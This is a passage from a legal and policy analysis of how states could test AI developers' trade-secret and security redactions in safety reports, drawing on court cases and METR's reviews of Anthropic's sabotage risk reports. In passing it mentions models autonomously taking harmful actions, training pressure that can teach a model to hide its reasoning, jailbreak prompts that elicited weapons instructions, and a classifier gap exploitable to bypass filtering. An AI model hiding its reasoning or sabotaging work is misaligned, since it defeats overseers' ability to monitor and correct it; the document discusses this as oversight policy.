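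The developer could instead bear both burdens. It would have to produce the evidence, and it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The Wyoming Supreme Court took this approach in a case about fracking chemicals, when it put the burden of proof on Halliburton and the official who had approved the secrecy claims.

Given the default rule in *Schaffer*, a legislature that wants to put either burden on the developer should say so in the statute. New York's new AI office could probably impose the burden of production by rule. The burden of persuasion, which decides who loses a lawsuit when the evidence is evenly balanced, seems more like a matter for the legislature.

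### When the burden of persuasion changes the result

The burden of persuasion rarely decides a case, though legislators may be tempted to spend most of their effort on it. Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, the decision-maker thinks a trade secret claim is 45% likely to be valid. If the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more than 50% likely, the state wins whether it has to prove the claim invalid or the developer has to prove it valid. Under this standard, the burden matters only if the decision-maker thinks the claim is exactly 50% likely to be valid.

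The standard of proof matters in a much wider range of cases. If the state must show with 75% certainty that the claim is invalid, it loses the same case because it has shown this with only 55% certainty.

| Chance that the claim is valid | State must show it is invalid, above 50% | Developer must show it is valid, above 50% | State must show it is invalid, at least 75% | Developer must show it is valid, at least 75% |
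|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| 45% | Published | Published | Stays redacted | Published |
| 50% | Stays redacted | Published | Stays redacted | Published |
| 60% | Stays redacted | Stays redacted | Stays redacted | Published |
| 80% | Stays redacted | Stays redacted | Stays redacted | Stays redacted |

(Courts express their standards in words, so 75% is only an illustration of a demanding one.)

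A legislature might require strong proof from the state because publication is irreversible, whereas a state that wrongly loses can try again next year. Suppose that wrongly publishing a real secret does three times as much harm as wrongly leaving a bad redaction in place. If *p* is the chance that the developer's secrecy claim is invalid, leaving the redaction has an expected harm of *p*, and publishing the passage has an expected harm of 3(1 − *p*). Publishing is better only when *p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or above 75%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

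So the choice of a standard of proof depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. Developers can fairly say that a lost secret may be worth a lot of money, but the harm from a delay can also be irreversible. If the passage describes a dangerous weakness in a model that millions of people are using, publishing it after the company has retired the model doesn't help them. It's hard to see why harm to the company should always count three times as much as harm to the public, so the balance of probabilities seems a reasonable default.

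### Why production matters more

All those percentages apply only when the decision-maker has some evidence to assess. In a dispute over a redaction, the developer holds nearly all of it: the redacted passage, the test records, the list of employees who can open the file, and the agreements with outside evaluators. An attorney general who has to produce evidence first may have only a blacked-out passage and a one-line note.

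Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, analyze this with a simple economic model. (They use "burden of proof" for what most lawyers call the burden of production.) In their model, whoever bears the burden presents the evidence only if it is favorable, and the other side presents nothing. The cheapest rule therefore depends on how much each side would have to spend and how often each side is right. The state should bear the burden if this holds:

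*chance that the claim is invalid × state's cost of showing so < chance that it is valid × developer's cost of showing so*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that it would cost the state $200,000 to show that a claim is invalid, including a subpoena fight and outside experts. The developer, which already has the records, could show that a claim is valid for $50,000. If 30% of challenged claims are invalid, putting the burden on the state costs an average of $60,000 per claim, and putting it on the developer costs $35,000. If only 10% are invalid, the averages are $20,000 and $45,000. The averages are equal when 20% of challenged claims are invalid.

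The calculation favors the state too much, because the model assumes that both sides know what the evidence contains. A state that hasn't read the passage can't spend money only on challenges to claims that turn out to be invalid. As Hay and Spier note, a plaintiff who can't tell which of a defendant's files are useful may demand and search all of them. If the state had to spend $200,000 on every challenge to find out whether the claim was valid, it would be cheaper for the developer to bear the burden of proof, whatever the share of invalid claims.

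In their model, a decision-maker can also draw an inference from silence. If a developer could easily prove that only twelve people had access to a test result, and knows it will lose without proof, its failure to produce the access log suggests that the log would hurt its case. When the evidence is perfectly reliable, this inference holds whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%. The inference is weaker if the developer has another reason to withhold the evidence, such as fear of a leak, so it is fair only if the developer can submit the evidence confidentially.

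These arguments don't show that the developer should also lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. Its access to the records is a good reason to make it hand them over, but once it has, the state can read them too. In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. A redaction dispute is about the developer's conduct, so this would put the burden on the state. The argument has less force where the state has no evidence of its own, but it suggests that the developer shouldn't automatically bear the burden of proof as well as the duty to produce the records.

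If a legislature can pass only one change, it should require the developer to produce evidence for its redactions. Also placing the burden of persuasion on the developer, on the balance of probabilities, would decide a few very close cases. The argument for doing so is that the developer is relying on an exception to a duty to publish.

### What the developer would have to show

Anyone claiming a trade secret has to start by identifying it. Proskauer's *Advanced Modular Sputtering, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2005) describes a California case in which a manufacturer accused two former employees of using its trade secrets to build a competing machine. The trial court wouldn't let the manufacturer demand any evidence until it had identified the secret with "reasonable particularity", as a state statute requires. A company defending a redaction should have to be at least that specific, especially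 since the court hearing xAI's suit against California criticized xAI for describing its secrets too abstractly.

The developer must then prove each element of a trade secret and, under the AI laws, that the redaction was necessary. It might support each part of its claim as follows:

| What the developer must show | Evidence it could produce | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the secret is | The exact number, sentence or method, set apart from the text around it | A label such as "our evaluation methodology" |
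| The company protects it | Access logs, a list of who can open the file, confidentiality agreements with evaluators | An evaluator received it without any duty to keep it secret |
| It is not generally known | A search of the company's own papers, system cards, talks and patents, and of what rivals have published | Another company has already published the same method |
| Outsiders can't infer it from the model | The results of an attempt to recover it by querying the model | A researcher with an ordinary account gets roughly the same score |
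| It is valuable because it is secret | An explanation of what a rival would do with it, and what time or money the rival would save | "Competitors would find this useful" |
| The redaction is necessary | The narrower redactions and rewordings the company considered, and why each would reveal the secret | Replacing one number with a range would have been enough |

As for the row on inference, Section 322, the federal rule on chemical names, has a separate condition on reverse engineering, but the general definition of a trade secret in California's Civil Code does not. Inference still matters in California because a fact that rivals can quickly work out has little value as a secret. For example, if a developer redacts the rate at which its model refuses dangerous chemistry questions, anyone can estimate that rate by sending the model a few thousand such questions and counting the refusals.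 But querying the model would not reveal which documents the company removed from the training data to keep the model from learning the subject.

If the redacted result came from the released version of the model, a reviewing body could ask the developer to give a few outside testers ordinary access, a fixed budget and perhaps a week to estimate the redacted fact. Close estimates would cast doubt on the developer's claim that the fact is hard to infer. If the testers failed, that would be much better evidence for the claim than an executive's opinion.

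Commercial value is likely to be the most contested element when a result is embarrassing. A developer might argue that disclosing a bad score would cause competitive harm because rivals would quote it in their advertising. Customers might leave, but they would do so because they had learned something true about the product. If that kind of harm were enough, every bad safety result would be a trade secret. The better reading is that a rival must be able to use the information in its own work, for example to skip an expensive experiment. The wording of the definition leaves this open, so a legislature should settle it.

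### The three-step burden in Bridgestone/Firestone

California courts already divide the burden of proof when one side in a lawsuit wants to see the other's trade secret, following the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1992). Lydia Rios died in a car accident in 1988, allegedly because the tread came off a Firestone tire. Her family sued and asked for the formulas of the rubber compounds. The trial judge ordered Firestone to hand them over under a protective order limiting how the family could use them.

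The appeal court reversed the order and set out three steps:

1. The company has to establish that it has a trade secret.
2. The person who wants the secret has to make a specific initial showing that it is relevant and necessary to proving or defending a material part of the case, and that it is reasonable to think it essential to a fair result.
3. The company has to demonstrate any disadvantage it claims a protective order would have. Either side may propose a less intrusive alternative to disclosure, but the company has to show that the alternative would be as fair to the other side and not unduly burdensome.

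The judge then weighs both sides' interests. If the requester has made the showing in step 2, the judge must order disclosure unless withholding the secret would cause no fraud or injustice.

The family lost at step 2. Their expert said the formulas would help him work out whether the tire had a design defect or a manufacturing defect. But he didn't explain why the tire's specifications, which Firestone had not claimed as secret, weren't enough, and he had drawn conclusions from specifications alone in another case. The California Court of Appeal concluded that the formulas would be helpful, but that nobody had shown they were necessary.

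The court contrasted this with a 1924 case in which a flare had exploded in a worker's hand. The manufacturer had to reveal what was in the flare because its composition could be the "very crux" of the worker's claim. The court also cited a 1985 labor case in which the business had to prove both that its records were trade secrets and how disclosing them would harm it. In 2011 the Court of Appeal applied the rule to software, overturning an order to produce source code. *California Court of Appeal Reverses Trial Court Order Compelling Disclosure* describes that decision, which is unpublished.

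Bridgestone/Firestone would matter directly if California's attorney general sued over a redacted report and demanded the original. The developer would have to prove that the redacted passage was a trade secret, and the attorney general would have to show why the state needed it. Showing need should be fairly easy if the suit is about whether the developer was entitled to remove the passage, since the text would be as central to the case as the contents of the flare. It would be harder if the attorney general wanted the developer's entire evaluation code to check one redacted score.

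A legislature could borrow the first step for a new challenge procedure, along with the rule that the company must justify its proposed alternatives. The second step fits badly. Rios's family wanted Firestone's formulas for their own lawsuit, so it was reasonable to ask why they needed them. But the law already requires a developer to publish its reports, and a state that had to show why it needed a particular passage would struggle, as the family did, to explain why something it hadn't read was important.

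But the state could use the court's distinction between helpful and necessary, because the redaction clause in the AI laws also depends on the word "necessary". The state could argue that the word should mean more than "helpful" for a developer, as it did for the grieving family. Blacking out a whole page helps to protect a number on it, but may not be necessary. The two laws serve different purposes, so the analogy isn't binding, but it is a sensible reading of the word.

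### A lower bar for confidential information

A trade secret claim is harder to prove than a claim that information is merely confidential, and the gap widened in 2019. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information from release. A South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps each year from 2005 to 2010. The department refused to tell it, and the dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

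At the time, many federal courts treated information as confidential only if its release was likely to do substantial competitive harm. Over two days of evidence in the trial court, witnesses explained that retailers use computer models to choose new locations, that estimating a rival's sales is slow and expensive, and that the models work much better with the real figures. The judge accepted that disclosure could do some competitive harm but not that it would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the data.

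The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The test does not require substantial harm. The Court left open whether information loses its protection if the government gave no assurance. The dissenting justices would have required a showing of some harm.

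The decision interprets one word in a federal statute, so it doesn't define "trade secrets" in state AI laws. But if a state wrote "confidential business information" into a challenge procedure and its courts followed the federal reading, a developer could defend redacting almost any internal passage with a sworn statement that it never publishes such things, plus the state's own promise to protect what it receives. The developer wouldn't have to explain what a rival could do with the passage. Keeping the words "trade secrets" preserves that requirement, which developers will find the hardest to meet for a summary of test results.

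The simpler test is quicker to apply, though. Proving competitive harm took a two-day trial, while nobody disputed that the retailers kept their data secret. A state that insists on evidence of commercial value should expect longer hearings. The retailers' witnesses also gave the kind of evidence a state should ask for. They explained how a rival would use the data, what it relied on instead, and how the real data would improve on that. An AI developer could do the same by saying, for example, that rivals currently estimate a safety filter's effect from small experiments, and that the redacted figure would let them skip a large one.

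Developers would probably cite another part of the ruling, where the Court declined to read the exemptions narrowly just because the statute's purpose is disclosure, and said they deserve "a fair reading". They would want the redaction clause read the same way. But a fair reading of a clause that permits "necessary" redactions still has to give that word some effect, so that argument seems unlikely to justify a redaction that removed too much.

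### When the developer has to write its reasons down

A state could require developers to substantiate their redactions when they file a document. Hattingh's proposal would do this, and EPA does it for most confidentiality claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act. California law has examples of requiring substantiation at two later points.

Section 25257 of the state's Health and Safety Code, which FindLaw reproduces, covers information that companies give to the Department of Toxic Substances Control. A company marks trade secrets when it submits the information, but has to support the claim only if the department asks in writing. When a member of the public requests the information, the department notifies the company immediately. The department must decide on the claim within 60 days of the request, but no sooner than 30 days after notifying the company. If it decides to release the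 information, it gives the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can go to court. If the company doesn't, the information could become public about three months after the request. The section sets no deadline for the company's supporting evidence.

California Health and Safety Code *§ 111822.5* (2020) requires menstrual product makers that keep an ingredient secret to maintain a justification for the secrecy. They must give it to the attorney general on request for an audit, but submit nothing to the state before then.

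| | On filing | On request | Kept ready for audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must have its reasons | When it submits the document | When the state asks | At all times |
| Cost if nobody challenges the claim | Highest | Almost none | Moderate |
| What the state has before it asks | The full reasons | Only the claim | Only the claim |
| Main weakness | The state has to store and read everything | The company can invent reasons afterwards | The file may be thin or missing, and nobody notices |

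A note written on the day of publication is more likely to give the real reason for a redaction than an explanation written two years later. By then, the company will ask its lawyers for the best available argument, and the engineers who wrote the passage may have left. If the note shows that the company redacted a result because its lawyers were nervous about it, the trade secret claim will probably fail.

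Letting developers keep their reasons on file, ready for audit, would suit most redactions in an AI framework. Developers already have to retain the unredacted text for five years, and they could store with it a dated page of reasons, signed by someone who knew why the company removed the passage. This would also keep a list of the company's most valuable secrets out of a government database. But it works only if the attorney general audits the files, and the example of menstrual products offers little obvious evidence of how often that happens. For redactions in the summaries of test results, requiring developers to file their reasons on the day of publication would be safer, because companies have the most to hide in those passages and delay matters most there.

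### Objections on cost and delay

A developer could object that a serious justification takes up the time of researchers, who are scarce. Only a researcher can explain why knowing a particular fact would save a rival six months, even if a lawyer can describe the access controls. A framework with forty redactions might require forty such explanations, and it's possible nobody would read them.

Much of this work is already part of complying with the law. The law firm ZwillGen tells developers that their legal teams will have to assess which parts of protocols and test results they can safely withhold under SB 53. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, advises them to keep audit trails and track their redactions. A company that follows this advice has already decided on each passage and recorded the decision, so the main extra work is recording the reasons in enough detail. Hattingh likewise argues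 that his changes would not overburden developers.

The objection is stronger against a rule requiring full proof for every redaction. By Hay and Spier's calculation, such a rule wastes money if nearly all redactions are valid. A state could ask the developer for a page of specific facts at the start, and for sworn statements, logs and experiments only if a redaction is challenged. It could also let one explanation cover every passage that contains the same secret.

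Delay would be a more serious worry if a developer needed an official's approval of its redactions before releasing a model, since waiting several weeks could cost it far more than any penalty in the AI laws. Review after publication, as under section 322, avoids that problem. The developer might still complain, correctly, that it has to defend old documents while preparing new ones, but it chose how much to redact.

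Martinez notes that a developer may breach its confidentiality agreements with other businesses if it redacts too little, and risks state penalties if it redacts too much. A duty to substantiate redactions would add paperwork, since the developer might need a statement from an evaluator whose test questions it had withheld. But it would also specify what evidence is enough, which the current laws do not.

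A last objection is that a company could lose a valuable secret because someone filled in a form badly. EPA has indeed rejected some claims for procedural reasons. The simplest answer is to give the developer one chance to correct an incomplete justification, within perhaps ten business days. A longer period or a second chance would give developers a reason to file a vague justification and wait to see whether the state objected.

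## How a claim can be tested without revealing the secret

A developer can't prove that a test score is valuable to its rivals without showing somebody the score. Courts and agencies therefore control who reads the full text, what they can take away, and how much of the reasoning becomes public.

### Two copies and an index

The developer would prepare two copies of its report, as companies do for the EPA when they withhold a chemical's name. The public copy would have numbered gaps where passages were removed, and the sealed copy would show those passages highlighted.

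The sealed copy needs an index. The usual model is the Vaughn index, named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who asked the US Civil Service Commission for its reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, giving only general reasons. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington objected that only the government knew what the documents contained, so neither Vaughn nor the judge could properly test the refusal. The court required the government to list what it withheld and match each item to an exemption and a reason. Federal agencies now routinely produce such lists when someone sues them under the Freedom of Information Act.

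An index for a transparency report might contain entries like these:

| No. | What is missing | Ground | Why a smaller redaction would not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One number: the score at which the company adds safeguards against cyberattacks | Trade secret | Rivals could work out the score from a range and the company's published results |
| 2 | One paragraph: how testers phrased questions about nerve agents | Public safety | Any accurate paraphrase would teach the technique |
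| 3 | Two sentences: the result of a sabotage test | Trade secret | "Competitors would benefit" |

The third entry doesn't answer the question in the last column, so an official could reject it at once. If a full answer would reveal the secret, the developer can put it in a sealed copy of the index and publish a shorter answer.

### Seventy-five rulings in Los Angeles

In a recent California case, a judge worked through such a list. BI Incorporated, which makes GPS devices for tracking people on parole, had bid for a state contract. In September 2024, the California Department of Technology told BI that someone had requested the 562-page bid. The department was willing to black out less than BI wanted, and gave the company until October 21 to get a court order.

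In *BI Incorporated vs. California Department of Technology* (2024), Los Angeles judge Curtis Kin ruled on the disputed redactions one by one. His table has 75 entries, nearly all with a reason of a few sentences or a reference to an earlier entry. He allowed 45 redactions in full and 11 in part, and refused 19.

BI could withhold a supplier's name, because it kept the name confidential and had spent time vetting the supplier. It had to disclose its research spending, because it hadn't shown how a competitor would profit from the figure. It could hide how it protects its systems against viruses, but not the fact that it uses anti-virus software. Kin also allowed some passages to be redacted only in part. In one, BI could remove how quickly it answers calls from parole agents, but had to leave in how many calls it makes and how long its training lasts. His public ruling gave only the first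 and last words of the phrase to be removed, which identified it exactly without repeating it in full.

Nobody opposed BI in court. The department stood by its own version but had said it would not contest BI's. Kin still refused a quarter of BI's redactions. Waymo's suit against the DMV was just as one-sided, but the judge there protected all the disputed passages together. When each redaction has a separate entry, a judge can see which ones have no supporting evidence, even without an opponent to point it out.

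The ruling also came quickly, 26 days after BI's application. Kin sealed the USB drives containing both sides' proposed versions and ordered BI to file a public copy by November 20 with only the redactions he had approved.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. It is tentative, so the judge could still change it after hearing the parties, and a search by case number turns up no final order. It also concerned a preliminary injunction, so BI had to show only that it would probably win at trial. But the format doesn't depend on the ruling's tentative status or the standard of proof, and a state could require any reviewing body to use it.

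### Private inspection and protective orders

Kin evidently read the highlighted passages himself, since he describes what they cover. Lawyers call this *in camera* review, and it is the most direct way to check a company's description of its own text.

Under California's Evidence Code, a judge who can't otherwise rule on a trade secret claim can order the owner to disclose the secret in chambers. The owner can keep everyone else out of the room, which protects the secret. But a developer could exclude the attorney general's lawyers and their expert, and the judge might then hear only the developer's account of what a scoring formula means. A law on AI redactions should let at least one lawyer and one technical expert for the state attend.

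They would be bound by a protective order, a court order that limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. In one California lawsuit, the technology company Trace3 relied on an agreed order with two levels, "confidential" and "highly confidential". The stricter level typically admits only the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts, not its employees. A state doesn't compete with AI developers, so its own staff could usually have full access. The stricter level would matter for a researcher who joined the case, or an expert who might later work for a rival.

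A protective order doesn't automatically seal what the parties file in court. Trace3 was on its eighth motion to seal. California's court rules require an overriding interest in secrecy and forbid sealing more than necessary, but a request that nobody opposes can become a formality. In Arian (2024), another Los Angeles judge sealed business records for the health insurer Kaiser, noting that the court had sealed the same documents before and that the plaintiff had filed no opposition. A statute could avoid repeated motions by keeping the disputed passages sealed until the final decision. The statute should then require the reviewing body to unseal whatever failed the test.

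### Neutral experts

A judge or state lawyer will often need help with the main factual question, which is what the redacted passage would let a competent rival do that it can't do already. Courts can appoint their own experts to answer such questions, but independent experts are hard to find in AI. Many of the people who could judge a method for detecting sabotage work for a developer, used to, or hope to.

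METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims, is about as independent as experts in this field get. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but developers have given it access to models and free usage, which it also uses in its research. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need for the companies' money, but it depends on their cooperation because only they can give it access to their unreleased models. An expert in that position might hesitate to call a developer's trade secret claim baseless.

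A state can reduce these conflicts but not eliminate them. It could pay the expert from fees charged to all large developers, require the expert to disclose shareholdings and recent employment, and let both sides object to a proposed expert. An expert who has just left the developer is likely to be biased. One who is about to join a rival is more likely to leak the secret, so the state would want to ban experts from related work for competitors for about a year afterwards. Too many such rules would leave nobody to appoint, so using two experts with different, disclosed ties may be more realistic than finding one with none.

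### A decision the public can read

The reviewing body should publish its decision on each redaction with a reason, and put anything that would reveal the secret in a sealed annex. Kin's table shows how much can be made public. Readers can see from it that BI may conceal how its staff can tell whether someone has tampered with a monitor. That is enough for them to judge whether the ruling makes sense, but it doesn't help anyone tamper with a monitor.

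The annex should be short. If the state puts most of its reasoning there, readers will see only a redacted version of the decision, as well as of the report. An appeal court would receive both the public decision and the annex.

### What METR could read and what it could not demand

Anthropic has voluntarily let METR read unredacted material since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the risk that the company's deployed models would take harmful actions on their own, and described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own policy. METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts, some internal documents, and answers to its follow-up questions.

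METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the scope of the redactions, whether their stated reasons were right, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions relatively small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence that one model was not dramatically more capable than an earlier one. The public report then disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the difference in computing power used to train the two models, but not the estimate itself.

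METR learned at least as much from asking questions as from reading. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. A state official who could read the blacked-out passages but not ask questions would have missed this.

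But METR depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. It couldn't directly verify the computing estimates, and by the time it published, it had managed to interview only one employee to check the company's written answers. It couldn't publish those answers.

The next report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside.

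A state applying the AI laws to the same passages might have been stricter. METR weighed benefits against drawbacks, but the laws allow a redaction only if it is necessary to protect a trade secret or another listed interest, and commercial sensitivity alone is not listed. If a company can publish part of a passage with little harm to itself, it is hard to argue that removing the whole passage is necessary. So at least one of the five redactions, and perhaps two, would have needed a better justification in a document required by law, even though METR, a well-informed reviewer, considered all five reasonable.

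Private access can also expose a misleading statement where nothing has been redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, as the company defined that threshold. Through correspondence, METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR called the claim inaccurate and said it expected Anthropic to correct it. The report's section on automated R&D relied heavily on non-public evidence but contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, and METR did not assess whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A challenge procedure limited to redactions would likewise leave such omissions unexamined.

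For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also remove confidential information from what METR published and veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and METR made only one minor change to protect information about training, but METR wants to end the general veto. METR also ran a pilot with several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

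The limits became more obvious in November 2026, when METR published an roughly 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted evidence, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The report included a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss, but METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

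A state reviewer would need the powers METR lacked: to demand the original text and supporting records, to publish its opinion without the developer's consent, and to either order disclosure or ask a court to do so. METR's reviews do suggest that a developer can let outsiders read its redacted passages without the contents becoming public.

### The risk of theft

Developers may object that a state office holding their secrets would attract thieves. METR's experience partly supports this objection. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole an access key to publicly available models from a researcher's personal server, where a faulty app had silently turned off its login check. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 in free credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because it normally uses models very heavily.

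In May, attackers used AI agents to probe METR's systems, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models. METR had also accidentally left open a route to unpublished data in a database that was meant to cover only public models but also contained results from private ones. An outside researcher found and reported the flaw. METR saw no sign that the attackers had exploited it, and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

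METR keeps its most sensitive information, such as how companies train their models and when they will release them, behind separate barriers. Many passages that an AI developer redacts would belong in that category. An attorney general's office with no AI specialists may well be less careful with them.

That objection applies to storing the text, but a state can read the text without storing it. An official could inspect the original on the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors will, under limits on notes and copying. The developer could check the notes for secrets but shouldn't be able to remove criticism. One visit might be enough for a disputed sentence or test score. This is less convenient for the state, because its official can't easily consult colleagues and the developer can see which passages the official focuses on.

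If the state leaves the original with the developer, it also needs a way to know that nobody has changed it. On publication day, the developer could file a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full document. Changing a single letter would produce a different hash, and nobody can work out the document from the hash. The developer should add a long random string to the document first. Otherwise, if the only redaction were a score between 0 and 100, an outsider could try every possible score until the hash matched. If the dispute went to court, the judge could check the developer's copy against the hash.

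At that stage the court or its expert might need copies, but only of the disputed passages. These would probably fill a few pages, which the state could keep on paper or on a computer with no network connection and return or destroy after any appeal. The state could also make leaking them a crime. Under the 1986 federal act on chemical hazards, anyone who knowingly and willfully discloses a protected trade secret faces a fine of up to $20,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A similar penalty should deter officials and experts from selling or gossiping about what they read, but it won't deter a foreign hacker, so having few copies is the better protection.

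### Public records requests

If a developer does send its unredacted framework to a state, its protection would depend on the general exemptions in the state's public records law:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the general exemptions protect | Trade secrets, unless secrecy would conceal fraud or work injustice; other records if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs disclosure | Trade secrets, and business information whose release would substantially injure the company's competitive position | Trade secrets and business information supplied as confidential, if disclosure would cause competitive harm |
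| Who has to prove that an exemption applies | Whoever opposes disclosure | The company, if it asked for protection when it filed | The public body, by clear and convincing evidence |
| What the AI law adds for unredacted documents | Nothing for frameworks | Nothing for frameworks | An exemption for audit reports only |

A valid trade secret in a framework would therefore probably be safe in all three states. Developers would have the least assurance in Illinois, where they would depend on officials to meet a demanding standard of proof. Protection is less certain for passages withheld for security reasons. In California, it would mostly depend on the balancing test in the table, which Kin applied to BI's public safety claims. New York exempts records that could endanger someone's life or safety or compromise the security of information technology. Those exemptions would cover some passages,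 but not every claim about national security.

Any of the states could fix this with a sentence exempting each redacted passage for as long as its redaction stands.

### Redactions on security grounds

A developer that redacts a passage on cybersecurity, public safety or national security grounds should have to explain who could misuse the passage, what they could do with it, and how much it would add to what is already public. Trade secret evidence doesn't settle such a claim. A company's access logs, for example, show that it kept the passage confidential, but not that publishing it would help an attacker.

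In the BI case, Kin allowed the company to redact information that could help someone evade monitoring. He didn't allow it to redact the number of GPS readings it processed per day or the cities where it had data centers, because it hadn't shown that disclosing them would be dangerous. In an AI report, a reviewer might let a developer remove the prompts that got weapons instructions out of a model but still require it to publish how often those prompts worked.

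Security claims did much better than trade secret claims in the BI case. Of the 45 redactions Kin allowed in full, 37 rested only on safety or security, and more than two dozen entries cite the same paragraph of one declaration. Security claims succeeded partly because details of a parole monitor are useful to someone trying to defeat it. But Kin also found it "unclear" what economic value BI got from keeping its training topics secret, then let BI redact them because offenders could exploit them. A developer with a weak trade secret claim therefore has a reason to add a security claim.

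It might do so sincerely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions to METR's November study in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had withheld exactly what was driving the speedup because it was commercially sensitive and because it might show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

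If faster AI progress is dangerous, slowing rivals is a serious reason to withhold information. But accepting that reason would let a developer withhold almost any valuable fact about training a frontier model on public safety grounds, even if it failed to prove that the fact was a trade secret. A legislature could limit the public safety ground to information that would help someone cause a specific kind of harm, such as building a weapon or evading a safeguard. Developers could then withhold general research advances only as trade secrets, which would require them to show the advances' commercial value. Someone who thinks the race between developers is the main danger would reasonably object to this limit, but it's hard to see how a state official could apply the broader version.

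The law could make relabeling harder by requiring the developer to declare every ground for a redaction on the day it publishes, and allowing it to add another later only if the facts change. The reviewer could also check whether the passage is treated as dangerous within the company. If hundreds of employees can open a file with no special restriction, a claim that its contents could help terrorists is harder to believe.

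A security reason for a redaction can also expire. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, one of the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Announcing such a gap while it is open would help people get past the filter. Once the gap is closed, secrecy usually protects mainly the company's reputation. A redaction of an unfixed weakness should therefore end when the company fixes it, unless the details would still help someone attack other systems.

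National security claims are the hardest for a state to test, because federal agencies control access to classified information. Some state homeland security officials have federal clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to see a particular document. A state can't order the publication of a classified passage or read it without federal permission.

Most of what a developer writes about its own models won't be classified, however sensitive it is, because the federal classification system generally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons information is an exception. A reviewing body could begin by asking whether a federal agency has classified the passage or directed the company in writing not to publish it. If so, the body could confirm this with the agency, leave the passage redacted, and decide whether the developer needed to remove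 the text around it.

If no agency has done so, the claim rests on the company's opinion about national security, which a state official can examine without a security clearance. The reviewing body could invite the relevant federal agency to comment by a deadline, using a channel the agency considers secure, and keep the passage sealed in the meantime. If the agency didn't answer, the state could decide the claim based on the developer's evidence.

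## When safety information should be published even if it is a trade secret

A developer can win a challenge to a redaction and still leave the public unable to judge its model. Suppose a developer redacts its account of a sabotage test, and the reviewing body finds that the developer invented the method, kept it secret, and would lose a real advantage if a rival read it. The body also finds that no smaller redaction would protect the secret. Under all three AI laws, the passage stays out of the report, however important it is for judging the model's safety.

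A challenge procedure can only enforce the law as written, and the redaction clause lets developers withhold trade secrets no matter how much the public needs the information. Tighter deadlines and a heavier burden of proof would expose false trade secret claims but would not affect valid ones. To make developers publish any actual trade secrets, a legislature would have to add a public-interest exception.

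### Hattingh's clause

States could use Hattingh's clause as a template. It would bar a developer from redacting information as a trade secret if disclosing it is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about the catastrophic risks a model poses, or about how the developer assesses and limits them.

The clause removes only the trade secret ground for redaction. A developer could still redact instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and it could withhold any trade secret that the public doesn't need. Hattingh prefers a general standard because nobody can predict which facts will be critical. He would let a legislature add specifics where it is sure of them, for example by exempting model weights or requiring developers to describe their safety tests well enough for readers to judge whether the tests are adequate.

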